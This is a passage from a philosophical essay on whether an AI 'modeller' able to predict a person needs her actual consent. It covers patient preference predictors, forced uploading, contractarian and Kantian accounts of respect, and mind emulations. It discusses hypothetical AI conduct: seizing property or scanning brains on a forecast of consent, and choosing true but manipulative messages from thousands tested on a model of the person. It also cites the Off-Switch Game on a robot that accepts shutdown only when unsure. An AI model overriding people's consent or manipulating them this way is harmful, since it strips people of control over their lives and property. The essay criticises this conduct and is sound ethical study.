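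The predictor would get 26 more decisions right in every thousand than relatives, who are right 68% of the time, but it would still get 294 wrong. These figures suggest that the predictor is no worse than relatives, which matters for patients who have no relatives to consult. They don't show that it is better, because they come from different people answering different questions.

In 2026 Earp and colleagues also took encouragement from the interview-based digital twins of about a thousand Americans. Those twins predicted people's answers to opinion surveys much better than their choices in economic games, and only a test could show whether a decision about a feeding tube is more like a survey answer or a choice in a game.

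No one can fully test predictions of consent, because the patients who matter most can't confirm them. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody will know whether she would have agreed. If she recovers, illness may have changed her, so she may not give the answer she would have given before. Researchers therefore put hypothetical cases to healthy people and compare their answers with the predictions. Earp and colleagues accept this as the best method available and point out that relatives' guesses are equally hard to check.

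### Objections to the predictors

Some critics argue that a decision respects a patient only if it rests on her own reasons, so an accurate prediction isn't enough. A prediction drawn from her age and postcode may be right without reflecting her values. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* calls this a threat to the patient's autonomy. The P4 answers part of the objection, since it uses what the patient herself wrote. Critics reply that a machine still can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues think this holds the machine to a higher standard than people. If S had told her husband last month that she would want a feeding tube, doctors would accept his report even if he didn't know why she wanted it.

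Patients may also care how others make decisions about them. S might be happy with the feeding tube but hate the thought of software reading her old messages to find out that she wanted it. Earp and colleagues would let people choose in advance whether to have a P4, which material it may use and how to weigh its predictions against their relatives' views. They cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

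The most serious technical worry is that a personalised model may fall back on the views most common in its original training data. The models Di Cursi and colleagues tested had a similar fault, and a P4 that shared it would fail patients with unusual wishes, who most need a personalised model. Earp and colleagues think better training could solve this problem, and say that only experiments can settle the question.

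Other critics doubt that personalisation is the right goal. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025), in *Critical Care*, describes a race towards increasingly complex models and argues that predictors must be clinically relevant. A doctor who has to decide tonight cannot use a model that takes weeks to build from ten years of emails.

### What changes when the patient can answer

All sides in this debate assume that the patient can't be asked. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* notes that doctors should be guided by the actual wishes of an adult who has the capacity to decide, and that substituted judgement begins when she loses it. If S woke up and refused the feeding tube, her refusal would settle the matter even if a P4 had given a 99% chance that she would accept it, and the prediction would simply have been wrong.

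Incapacity matters because a prediction of a patient's wishes replaces asking her, and an incapacitated patient can't be asked. If she is unconscious and bleeding to death, waiting until she can consent would kill her. Doctors who act on a prediction of her wishes aren't taking a decision away from her, because she can't make it. If she only needed a mole removed, they would wait for her to wake up and ask her.

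A modeller therefore can't avoid Aruna's objections by acting while she is asleep. Enoch thinks the main obstacle to treating the patient who fears needles disappears when he loses consciousness, but that patient needs blood immediately, whereas Aruna can be asked when she wakes at seven. The modeller also couldn't drug her and then claim that it had to rely on a forecast because she was unconscious.

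Prediction and consent can work together. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style proposed using a P4 to draft a person's living will while she can still read, correct and approve it. The draft would save her effort, and she would still make the decision. Similarly, a modeller could send Aruna a contract that already contained every term she would have asked for, and wait for her to sign it.

Consent also matters before the modeller predicts anything. Earp and colleagues would ideally have patients agree in advance to the use of their private data. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that an AI able to infer someone's inner thoughts from her public behaviour might violate her privacy merely by thinking. The modeller can't excuse this by predicting that Aruna would agree, at least when it begins, because it needs the model to make that prediction.

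### Four versions of forced uploading

Forced uploading is a harder case than the house because it could end Aruna's life or greatly extend it. Suppose the modeller has only a behavioural model of her and wants an emulation, perhaps because it wants a good translator or believes she would be better off living for centuries in a computer. The behavioural model is good enough to predict her answer to any request for a scan. The table applies three accounts of consent to four possible predictions.

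| What the modeller predicts | A forecast of consent is enough | The scan must fit her deep commitments | She must actually consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would refuse | Wrong | Wrong if she refuses on principle, less clear if she fears the scanner | Wrong |
| She would agree if asked | Permissible | Permissible if the answer reflects her commitments | Wrong until it asks |
| She would refuse now but be grateful afterwards | Wrong, unless later approval counts as consent | Depends on her commitments before the scan | Wrong |
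| She would agree only after a message chosen for its effect | Permissible if any message may come with the request | Doubtful, since the message may work against her commitments | Wrong if it never sends the message; otherwise depends on whether such consent is valid |

If Aruna would refuse, the modeller can defend uploading her only by claiming to know her better than she knows herself. Perhaps she longs to live for centuries and would refuse only because the scanner frightens her. Enoch considers a composer who insists that an apparent mistake in her score is deliberate. An editor who changes the note anyway may be serving her deeper musical aims, but he can't claim to be respecting her decision. The modeller would likewise be overriding Aruna's decision, and the change would be much larger.

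The case in which Aruna would agree if asked is the clearest test of whether asking matters. If asking matters only because it reveals what people want, she has no complaint about a scan she would have accepted. If consent is a power to permit the scan, which she has to exercise herself, the modeller has used her brain without permission it could have got by asking.

An agent that is less than certain of its predictions has a further reason to ask. Suppose it scans a million people because it predicts that each would agree, and 99.9% of those predictions are right. It will have scanned a thousand people who would have refused, and if the scan destroys the brain, it can't be undone. At the Swiss predictor's accuracy, about 294,000 of the million would have refused.

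Gratitude afterwards is weak evidence that the modeller was right. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist who is perfectly happy afterwards to have received a blood transfusion, and argues that overriding her commitment was still worse than overriding a fear of needles. The problem is greater if the treatment can change what a person values. Bostrom and Shulman warn of changes to a person's motives that she will be unwilling to reverse, because the new motives lead her to keep them. One of their safeguards is to let an earlier saved version of a digital mind see the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. Aruna has no saved version before her first scan, so the nearest equivalent is to describe the expected results to her and ask whether she approves.

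Sometimes a person refuses only because she has made a mistake. Enoch describes someone about to step on to an unsafe bridge. A bystander can't warn her in time because they share no language, but he may hold her back, since she would thank him once she understood. If Aruna refuses the scan because she wrongly thinks it will hurt, the modeller, unlike the bystander, has plenty of time to correct her and knows which explanation she would understand.

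That knowledge leads to the most troubling version, in which Aruna would agree only after reading a message the modeller chose for its effect. Suppose the modeller tests 10,000 messages on its model of her and finds 10 that would make her agree. It sends none of them and scans her anyway, on the ground that she would have agreed after reading message 4,071, although she would have refused after reading any of the 9,990 that failed. It could defend almost anything this way. The defence fails Enoch's test because the imagined conditions have to serve whatever makes consent valuable, and the modeller chose these only because they produce a yes.

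If the agent sends the message and she agrees, it has her actual consent, but that consent may not be valid. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) starts from the claim that consent is both extremely important and often suspicious. Ordinary opinion is fairly permissive. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, the abstract of an Oxford talk, reports studies in which people regarded consent as valid so long as the person was capable of deciding for herself, even if she didn't decide rationally or authentically in that instance. The abstract applies this to patients whom doctors have nudged, but a nudge from a doctor who has met a patient twice is very different from a message selected as the best of 10,000.

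Bostrom and Shulman are less permissive. They write that informed consent can't reliably protect even AI systems as capable as human adults if someone has engineered it. For people facing a very persuasive AI, they propose stronger standards of informed consent, and guardian AIs that would stand between the two. (Whether it is manipulation to choose a true message for its effect is a separate question.)

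### Goals and boundaries

An agent might accept that Aruna would refuse and scan her anyway, because it aims to make people as well off as possible and predicts that she would be happier as an emulation. The usual way to prevent this is to give the agent a constraint as well as a goal. Let $U(a)$ be the value of an action $a$, and let $P$ be the set of actions that don't cross anyone's boundaries without permission. The agent then chooses

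$$\max_{a \in P} U(a).$$

A forecast that Aruna will be grateful raises the value of scanning her, but doesn't move the scan into $P$. Her consent does.

Contributors to an online forum disagreed about whether the idea of a boundary is clear enough for this. One had described respect for boundaries as a constraint on how an agent acts rather than something it tries to maximise. Another asked what authority the idea had, and a third thought the essays behind it were far from rigorous. A fourth answered that nobody has a rigorous theory of human values, and that the everyday notion of respecting people's boundaries was good enough for this question.

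The everyday notion of a boundary is good enough for a brain scan, since cutting into someone's head crosses one by anyone's definition. It helps much less with an upload that needs no scan. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, says an upload might be a simulation built from enough data about a person's behaviour. If so, a modeller could make one of Aruna from her letters and bank records without going near her. Before ruling that out, the agent's designers would have to decide whether her boundaries include facts about her that other people already have.

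### Death, copying or survival

The harm from a forced scan depends partly on whether it destroys the brain, as current methods of mapping every connection do. A future scanner might copy Aruna without harming her, and she might not know it had happened.

The harm also depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a machine that scans a traveller, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. People disagree about whether he has travelled to Mars or died. In a later version, the machine leaves the original alive, and he can talk to his replica. The table shows what two common views imply for Aruna.

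| What makes her the same person | Destructive scan | Scan that leaves her alive |
|---|---|---|
| Her living body, including her brain | She dies, and the emulation is somebody else | She lives on, and the emulation is somebody else |
| Her memories and character | She survives as the emulation | She and the emulation both continue her earlier life |

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave arguments both for and against the view that a person survives being uploaded. If a scan leaves the original person alive, the emulation seems to be someone else. Destroying the original at the same moment wouldn't seem to turn the emulation into her, so a destructive scan kills her. On the other hand, suppose surgeons replace 1% of her brain with an equivalent computer every month. She seems to survive each operation, and so to survive all of them. It is hard to see why doing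 the same thing faster would kill her.

Asking the emulation would not settle whether it was Aruna, because it would remember being her and say it was her whichever view was correct. Its gratitude is therefore poor evidence that the scan was good for her. If the scan killed her, the gratitude is somebody else's. If the scan left her alive, she might be furious with the modeller even though the emulation was grateful.

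Bostrom and Shulman hold that an accurate emulation could be conscious, and that a person could survive as one much as a patient survives a coma. They also think that moving a digital mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in survival, and needn't be objectionable "if consensual". So even people who don't regard uploading as death may still require consent for it, just as an operation that saves a patient's life is still an assault if she has refused it.

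In a more direct example from the same forum, one participant believed that he would survive as a copy with his memories and ways of dealing with people. He would count even a six-month-old backup as himself, though he would lose half a year of experience. Another participant asked whether he would therefore accept forced destructive scanning. He said no, because people should make informed choices about whether and how they go on existing. For the same reason, he objected to denying a scan to people who want one. He was willing to describe the procedure to them as the death of one body and the creation of another, so that they could judge for themselves.

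Aruna's beliefs about survival can matter in the way that religion does for Enoch's patients. Suppose she is unconscious in a burning building, and a destructive scan is the only way the modeller can save anything of her. If she has long believed that she would survive as an emulation, scanning her is much like giving blood to a patient who would have accepted it. If she has always believed that a scan is death and that the emulation would be an impostor, scanning her is like giving blood to the Christian Scientist. She might be wrong, but it is her life and the modeller has no proof that she is.

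A secret scan that left Aruna alive would harm her in other ways. The modeller would have her passwords, her memories of other people's secrets and a copy that could compete for her job. She might also lose political rights. *3. Uploading* proposes that a person and all her copies share one vote and one set of human rights, so that nobody gains power by copying themselves. If the vote were split equally and the modeller secretly made nine copies of Aruna, she would be left with a tenth of a vote. The rule would need an exception for people who never agreed to be copied, and officials would have to identify them.

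## Reasons to respect motives that can be predicted

Asking for consent is one way to respect a person, but a modeller might doubt that it has any reason to respect Aruna. Darin Sunley's imagined AI viewed the human as a "deterministic process", and people don't usually think they owe a process respect. Suppose the modeller can trace everything Aruna will do to her affections, fears and habits. Whether those motives should still limit what it does depends on why anyone should respect another person's motives, and philosophers disagree about that.

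### Duties that rest on mutual advantage

Contractarians hold that moral rules are the terms that self-interested people would agree to live by. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, people are motivated to accept such rules because others could harm them and because everyone can gain by cooperating. Neither motive disappears just because one side is easy to predict.

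David Gauthier, who gave the most influential modern version of the view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), also proposed a way to set the terms. Each side compares what it concedes with the most it could have gained, and the fair deal makes the larger of these relative concessions as small as possible. If the house is worth £50,000 to Aruna and £70,000 to the modeller, their relative concessions at a price $p$ are

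$$\frac{70{,}000-p}{20{,}000} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p-50{,}000}{20{,}000}.$$

The larger of the two concessions is smallest at £60,000, where each side concedes half. A modeller that follows Gauthier's rule therefore pays £60,000, even though it knows the seller would accept £50,001.

The rule also stops the modeller from taking advantage of Aruna's kindness. Gauthier's bargainers count only what each wants for themselves, so if Aruna would take £4,000 less from a family with small children, that doesn't lower the fair price. The philosopher Susan Dimock warned that without such a rule, people who care about others could be exploited through that concern.

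Gauthier thought that self-interested agents would follow such rules because other people cooperate only with those they expect to be fair. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, notes that this argument works only if each participant has a reasonably good chance of telling what kind of decision-maker the other is. The modeller can tell this about Aruna, but she may be unable to tell it about the modeller. If she can't, the modeller gains nothing by being fair, as with its promise to pay for the house later.

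Unequal power is a bigger difficulty. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. A modeller that foresees every plot and alliance can remove that equality. Hobbes wrote that God's right to rule comes from irresistible power, and that a man with such power would have had no reason to refrain from ruling by it.

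In *Of Justice*, a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humans would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice. The creatures would own nothing and would have to give up whatever humans wanted. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that they could still resent their position. Their resentment would not change what humans owed them, because they could not act on it.

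Aruna can be predicted, but she can still refuse to sell and her neighbours can still punish a thief, so she isn't one of Hume's creatures. If nobody could stop the modeller, she would be one, and the modeller would have a reason not to be cruel to her but no duty to leave her the house. It would also be judging for itself whether she was that weak. Hume noted that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America had tempted them to imagine themselves in the modeller's position, and to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

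The house sale shows how closely the duty can follow power. Suppose the modeller could seize the house at a cost to itself of $c$ pounds in trouble and repairs, and would do so if they made no deal. Aruna would then have nothing without a deal, so she gains $p$ by selling at a price $p$. The modeller gains only $c - p$, the trouble that it avoids less the price. An equal split gives

$$p = \frac{c}{2}.$$

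If seizing the house would cost the modeller £5,000, the "fair" price is £2,500, and if seizing it would cost nothing, the price is zero. John Rawls described this kind of outcome as "to each according to his threat advantage".

Gauthier tried to prevent this with a further rule, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may enter the bargain from a position gained by making others worse off. The modeller then can't count the threat of seizure, and the price goes back to £60,000. Gauthier defended the rule on the grounds that people won't reliably keep an agreement they were forced into. This reason may not apply to the modeller, because a house sale can be over in an afternoon and the modeller can predict whether Aruna will keep her side. Gauthier also accepted that animals and people with the most severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

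Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that, on this view, justice ceases to apply when power is very unequal, which is when most people think it especially matters. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argued that contract theories merge two questions, who makes the rules and whom the rules are for. Someone too weak to help make the rules may still have a claim to their protection. Nussbaum's own theory begins with a list of things every person is entitled to be able to do, including hold property, so Aruna's title to her house wouldn't depend on whether she could defend it. The problem extends beyond Hobbes's followers to Rawls. Stark observes in *Contractarianism and cooperation* that Rawls based people's claims to justice on their being persons but also adopted Hume's idea that justice applies only among people of roughly equal ability.

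Contractarians have found some ways to protect the weak. Andrew Cohen suggested that Bob might refuse to make a contract with Jane unless she also recognised duties to his dog, Rosko. Similarly, Aruna's brother can insist that the modeller treat her justly if it needs his help. But her protection then depends on his affection and on the modeller's continuing need for him. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* argues that this kind of view could protect vulnerable people, but concedes that nothing guarantees it will.

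Critics also say that contractarians give the wrong reason for treating people well. If the modeller cheats Aruna and later loses business, contractarianism implies that it has misjudged its own interests, as it might by buying the wrong shares. It could be annoyed with itself, but it would have no reason to feel guilty about cheating her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the theory does include other people's concerns, through the bargain and the rule against making others worse off. This explains why Aruna's interests affect the rules, but the modeller's reason for obeying them is still self-interest.

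### Satisfying what a person wants

Many utilitarians hold instead that an agent should satisfy people's wants because it is good for people to have what they want. On this view, Aruna's power doesn't matter, and a better model of her helps the agent work out more accurately what to do for her.

But this also weakens the reason to ask her anything. Let $u$ be the value of an act to Aruna, which is negative if she would rather the modeller didn't do it. If the modeller asks first, it acts only when $u$ is positive. If it doesn't ask, it has to act on the average. Asking is therefore worth

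$$E[\max(u,0)] - \max(E[u],0),$$

where $E$ stands for the average over everything the modeller thinks possible.

Suppose the modeller is deciding whether to cut down an old tree in a woman's garden. She gains £300 from the felling if she dislikes the tree and loses £700 if she loves it. If there is an 80% chance that she dislikes it, felling the tree without asking gains her £100 on average and asking first gains her £240, so asking is worth £140. Asking is worth only £7 if the chance is 99%, and nothing if the modeller is certain. The modeller still has just as much reason to care whether the tree stands, but it no longer learns anything by asking.

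*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a mathematical model of a robot whose goal is to do what a human wants. In the model, the robot gains by letting the human switch it off if it is unsure what the human wants, but gains nothing if it is sure.

Aruna may want the modeller to ask, and a person who holds this view can count that want along with her others. If a telephone call costs £1, the modeller should call her if being asked is worth £20 to her, even though it knows what she will say, but should cut the tree down without calling if being asked is worth only 50p.

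Hume thought that sufficiently generous people would have no use for promises or property. People don't need a promise of help from a friend who already wants to help them and would refuse only if helping hurt him more than it benefited them. A modeller that gave Aruna's wants the same weight as its own would be such a friend, and it would never misjudge what helped her. It would have every reason to respect her motives but no reason to bargain with her, unless she enjoyed bargaining.

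Aruna's wants still compete with everyone else's. If enough people would enjoy a car park where her house stands, the modeller should knock it down. It may also be easier to change her wants than to satisfy them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined someone who offers to addict you to a harmless drug. You would wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which you would always have at hand. Few people think that satisfying this desire every day would make their lives go better. A modeller that knew which remarks would produce which desires could do something similar to Aruna by making her long for a small flat and then providing one.

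People who hold the view usually answer that only some wants count, such as those Aruna would have if she were calm and well informed. That rules out the drug. But the modeller then has to work out what a calm, well-informed Aruna would want, and it may set aside what the actual Aruna tells it.

### Predicting people and managing them

Immanuel Kant gave a reason for respect that doesn't depend on Aruna's power or the size of her wants. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that people must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end, a being who can set her own aims. Every buyer uses a seller as a means to get something. He treats her merely as a means if, for instance, he makes a promise he doesn't intend to keep, because she can't share in a purpose that he hides from her.

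Kant thought that we could predict a person's conduct and still respect her. He wrote in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that if we knew all of a person's motives and circumstances, we could calculate her future conduct as surely as an eclipse, and could still maintain that she was free. He defended this by distinguishing the person as she appears in time from the person as she is in herself, which many philosophers find hard to accept. But a simpler example also supports him. If someone offers Aruna £30,000 for a house that she values at £50,000, anyone can predict that she will refuse, because she can weigh reasons, and she would be harder to predict if she couldn't.

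Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (2003, first published in 1962) approached the matter through feelings such as resentment and gratitude, which people have towards those they deal with as fellow participants in a relationship. Towards someone who is severely deranged, they may instead take what he called the objective attitude, which notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe as regarding people as "needing to be treated or managed". Strawson argued that we adopt this attitude because someone can't take part in ordinary relationships, not because her behaviour has causes. Even a proof that all behaviour has causes, he argued, wouldn't show that everyone was in that condition.

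Bargaining with someone is not enough to show respect for them. Strawson wrote that someone who takes a wholly objective attitude toward another person can talk and even negotiate with them, but can't reason with them. So a modeller might bargain with Aruna and still be managing her, as a tourist gives a monkey fruit to get back a stolen hat.

Predicting someone's choice doesn't necessarily mean managing them. Suppose Mohan's wife knows, after thirty years of marriage, that he will agree to have her mother to stay for Christmas. She asks him anyway, and would drop the plan if he said no. She isn't managing him, although she is as sure of his answer as anyone could be. If she had already bought the train ticket and asked only to keep him in a good mood, she would be managing him, even if she was much less sure what he would say.

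The difference is what she would do if he refused. A modeller can meet the same standard if it would leave Aruna alone if she said no, even though it may be certain that she will say yes to £60,000. If it would take the house whatever she said, asking her is only a formality.

This test is less precise than it looks, because the wife might also choose her moment. If she waits until Mohan has had a good dinner, she is partly asking him and partly managing him. Bennett reports that he tried and failed to work out how far the two attitudes exclude each other, and that Strawson didn't take up the problem. Strawson allowed that people sometimes look at ordinary adults objectively, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of involvement. Part of his argument also depends on human psychology, because he doubted that people could give up resentment and gratitude altogether. That doubt doesn't apply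 to a modeller that has never felt either.

Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) appeals to claims rather than feelings. If a man is standing on your foot, you might get him to move by making him sorry that you are in pain, or you might demand that he move because he has no right to stand there. The demand treats him as answerable to you, and Darwall argued that people have the standing to make such demands of one another. Even if the modeller knows that Aruna is too busy to complain when it moves her fence, she still has the standing to complain, to insist on an explanation and to forgive the modeller, which doesn't do any of these for her by predicting her behaviour.

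Darwall also thought that anyone who makes such a demand must accept that the other person can make them too. If the modeller tells Aruna that she owes it the keys because she signed a contract, it treats her as someone who can bind herself and be responsible, and so as someone it can owe things to. A modeller might avoid this commitment by never demanding anything. It would arrange matters so that Aruna handed over the keys, and if she didn't, it would regard this as a fault in its plan rather than a wrong on her part. Darwall's argument does not seem to give such an agent a reason to start making demands.

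### Principles that a person could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a test that doesn't depend on whether anyone complains. An act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement. This is a contract theory too, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, contractualist theories like this one start from the equal moral status of persons rather than from self-interest. So Aruna's objections count even if she can't hurt the modeller.

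One principle would let anyone who can reliably predict an owner's price take the thing and pay that price. Aruna could object that she would lose control over when she moved, would have no chance to look for a better offer, and would have to trust the taker's word about what it had predicted. The modeller could object to a principle that required it to ask, because it would have to make a telephone call. Her objection is much stronger, so she could reasonably reject the first principle.

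Aruna's response function shows whether she would reject a principle, but not whether she would have good grounds for rejecting it. Suppose she is so timid that she would agree to any principle a confident stranger proposed. The modeller would correctly predict that she wouldn't reject the taking principle, but she could still reasonably reject it. Or suppose she is so spiteful that she would reject a principle allowing an ambulance to cross her lawn in an emergency. The modeller would correctly predict that too, but her rejection would be unreasonable.

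Critics of Scanlon argue that the idea of rejection is redundant. If Aruna can reasonably reject the principle because she would lose control of her home, then perhaps taking the home is wrong simply because she would lose that control. Scanlon's defenders reply that the test is a way to compare one person's objections with another's. On either view, the modeller needs to judge reasons. It might do this very well without consulting Aruna, but if it reasons correctly, it will conclude that it should ask her before taking her house.

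### A message chosen from a thousand

Besides choosing whether to ask Aruna, the modeller can choose how to ask. Suppose she is the responder in an ultimatum game over $10 and would need at least $3 to accept a plain offer. The modeller tries a thousand messages on its model of her and finds one, containing only true statements, that would make her accept $2. It sends that message and keeps $8 instead of $7.

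The modeller doesn't need to understand why a message works. Suppose that the effects of different messages on Aruna's minimum average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 31 cents. On average, the best of 10 messages would lower her minimum by about 48 cents, the best of 100 by 78 cents and the best of 1,000 by $1. Trying 10,000 would gain only another 19 cents. A human salesman also learns which lines work, but his failures lose him sales and put customers on their guard, whereas Aruna never hears the messages that the modeller rejects.

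Many people would call this manipulation, though philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups. In the first, a manipulator bypasses the other person's reason, for instance by influencing her without her noticing. In the second, he tricks her into a mistake, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or attention to the wrong thing. In the third, he pressures her in a way that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or sulking.

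True statements can do all of these. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent. The table shows how the accounts apply to five messages that the modeller's search might select.

| What the message does | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure |
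|---|---|---|---|
| Reminds her that $2 would pay a bus fare she had forgotten | No | No | No |
| Uses a rhythm that soothes her without her noticing | Yes | Only if calm is out of place | No |
| Reports that two friends took $2 and omits the nine who refused | Only in that she doesn't notice the omission | Yes | No |
| Mentions that her late mother thought her greedy | Not if she sees what it is doing | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved | Possibly |
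| Says that her neighbours will hear of a refusal and think her petty | No | No, if they will | Yes |

None of the accounts covers every doubtful message. The threat that Aruna's neighbours will scorn her doesn't count as manipulation if manipulation has to be hidden, because she can see what the modeller is doing. It doesn't count if manipulation has to be trickery either, because nothing in it misleads her. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which fits the cases better but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle answers that both lead people into mistakes. Someone who gives in to pressure acts against her better judgement, and someone who falls for a trick adopts a faulty belief or feeling.

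The reminder about the bus fare is the most instructive case, because it gives Aruna a good reason to accept and is acceptable under all three accounts. But the modeller sent it because it worked best, not because the reason was good, and would have sent the remark about her mother if that had worked a little better. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", which describes the modeller's search exactly.

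Michael Klenk defines manipulation by this kind of indifference. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he accepts that trickery explains many standard cases but rejects it as a general account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that someone manipulates a person by influencing her without caring whether the method reveals reasons to her. By that definition, the modeller is manipulating Aruna whichever message is chosen. The encyclopedia raises a similar question about software that tests versions of a web page and keeps whatever increases sales. Such software may mislead customers without anyone intending it, because nobody took care to prevent it.

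Aruna doesn't seem to have a complaint about receiving a useful reminder. But if the modeller uses this method on a thousand people, few of the messages it chooses are likely to be useful reminders, unless good reasons move people much more than flattery, guilt and soothing rhythms do. The people who receive the other messages have a complaint about the method.

Accounts of respect differ on what is wrong with the method. If respecting Aruna means satisfying her wants, the method is wrong because she loses a dollar, and there is no objection if the modeller gives it back or uses the message to help her instead. But most people think that manipulating someone for her own good is still wrong to some degree. Massimo Renzo's Kantian explanation is that the modeller relies on Aruna's ability to reason and uses it for the modeller's own ends. Even if the end is her happiness, the modeller is imposing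 it on her.

Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation takes away anyone's autonomy, since the person still makes the choice. She adds that people manipulate one another constantly and often harmlessly, especially when falling in love. This is a fair objection to forbidding all charm. But lovers can usually charm each other, and each can learn to see through the other's tricks. Aruna, by contrast, can't test a thousand messages on the modeller, and she won't get better at resisting a search that restarts each time from an exact model of her.

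Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. On this view, Aruna's complaint may be about her privacy, if the modeller built its model from data she never agreed to share. The complaint would disappear if she had shared the data freely, which seems too lenient on a modeller that then used it to make her feel guilty.

The modeller has a better defence than any of these, which is that it has to use some wording and knows the effect of every wording, including the plain one. It can't choose its words innocently, as an ordinary buyer can when he doesn't know what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the case of Jones, who is on a crowded train. The passengers can't help bumping into one another, but Jones didn't have to use the crowd as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closed.

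Still, the modeller needs some way to choose its words. It might write the message before consulting the model. It might also check whether the message would work if Aruna knew how it had been chosen. If she would accept $2 after reading it but demand $5 on learning about the search, her agreement depends on not knowing about the search. However, a message that relied on pressure from the neighbours could still pass this test, and a modeller could search for a way to disclose the search that didn't annoy her.

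A stricter rule would limit what the search can choose from. The modeller would first decide what an honest adviser would tell Aruna for and against the offer, and would then use its model only to find a way of explaining this that she would understand. Under this rule, it couldn't mention her mother or leave out the nine friends who refused. If an honest adviser would mention the forgotten bus fare, she may still accept $2, and the modeller will have persuaded her fairly.

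## The moral status of the model

Before the modeller sent Aruna its chosen message, it tried a thousand on its model of her. If the model is an emulation, each may have been read by someone who remembers Aruna's childhood, believes she is selling her house and feels insulted by a low offer. The modeller would then have avoided haggling with Aruna by making offers to many other people who never agreed to take part.

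A behavioural model of a human probably isn't a person, but it may fail to predict her response to an unfamiliar offer, such as a piano when the data on her includes nothing about pianos. An emulation would predict her response because it works as her brain does, but for the same reason it might be a person. The modeller therefore seems to have to choose between a model that may not be good enough to replace bargaining and one that may be a person.

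### Accurate models that are nobody

A machine can give accurate answers without having a mind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the present one and prints the next line. The machine would talk as well as the programmers do, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

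Nobody could build Block's machine, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ possible messages of 100 words, and the visible universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. But a table of Aruna's replies to 12,060 combinations of price, moving date and deposit would fit on a phone. So for a sale with so few terms, a model can be perfectly accurate without being a person.

The modeller still has to fill in the table, whether by guessing the entries with a behavioural model, running an emulation 12,060 times or asking Aruna. Running the emulation might wrong someone, even though using the finished table wrongs nobody. If Aruna's reply depends on the previous offer as well as the current one, the table needs about 145 million entries and still doesn't cover the piano.

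Some models fall between the table and the emulation, reproducing part of what happens in a person's head. Arbital's *Mindcrime* compares them to models of an aeroplane. A rough model needs only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but one good enough for engineers has to simulate the air flowing over the wings. As the predictions improve, the calculation comes to resemble a flight. A model of Aruna may likewise come to resemble her thinking, and nobody knows at what point that would matter morally.

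The modeller might run only part of an emulation, leaving out whatever makes the copy capable of suffering. But Aruna's anger at a low offer helps set the lowest price she will take, so a copy without anger would give the wrong price. The modeller could replace the anger with a rule, such as "an insulting offer raises her minimum by £2,000". That rule would work for kinds of insult that somebody has already measured, but could fail for a new kind.

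It could also calculate with probabilities instead of representing one exact version of her. An entry on mindcrime on the online forum LessWrong accepts that an efficient AI might do this, but points out that the parts still calculated in detail could be enough for consciousness. The model wouldn't have to be Aruna, or feel exactly as she does, to be a person. The dilemma can therefore be avoided for routine offers, but nobody has shown that it can be avoided for open-ended conversation.

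### Whether an emulation is conscious

Most of this matters only if an emulation can have experiences. Functionalists think it can, because they hold that mental states depend on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. David Chalmers defended a version of this view with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons give Aruna a chip that does exactly what one part of her visual system does, and a switch that alternates between the two. If the chip produced a different experience, her experience of a red apple might change from red to blue when she flicked the switch. But the chip sends the same signals to the rest of her brain, so she would notice nothing and go on saying that the apple looked red. Chalmers found it implausible that an attentive, rational person could miss such a change, and concluded that the chip produces the same experience. The same reasoning would apply if surgeons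 went on to replace the rest of her brain.

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a simulated brain has no thoughts or feelings unless the machine also has the brain's power to cause them. He compared it to a simulated storm, which leaves nobody wet. He also imagined a man who knows no Chinese and follows a rule book to open and close valves in a system of water pipes. The pipes reproduce the pattern of neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain and produce the right answers, but Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese.

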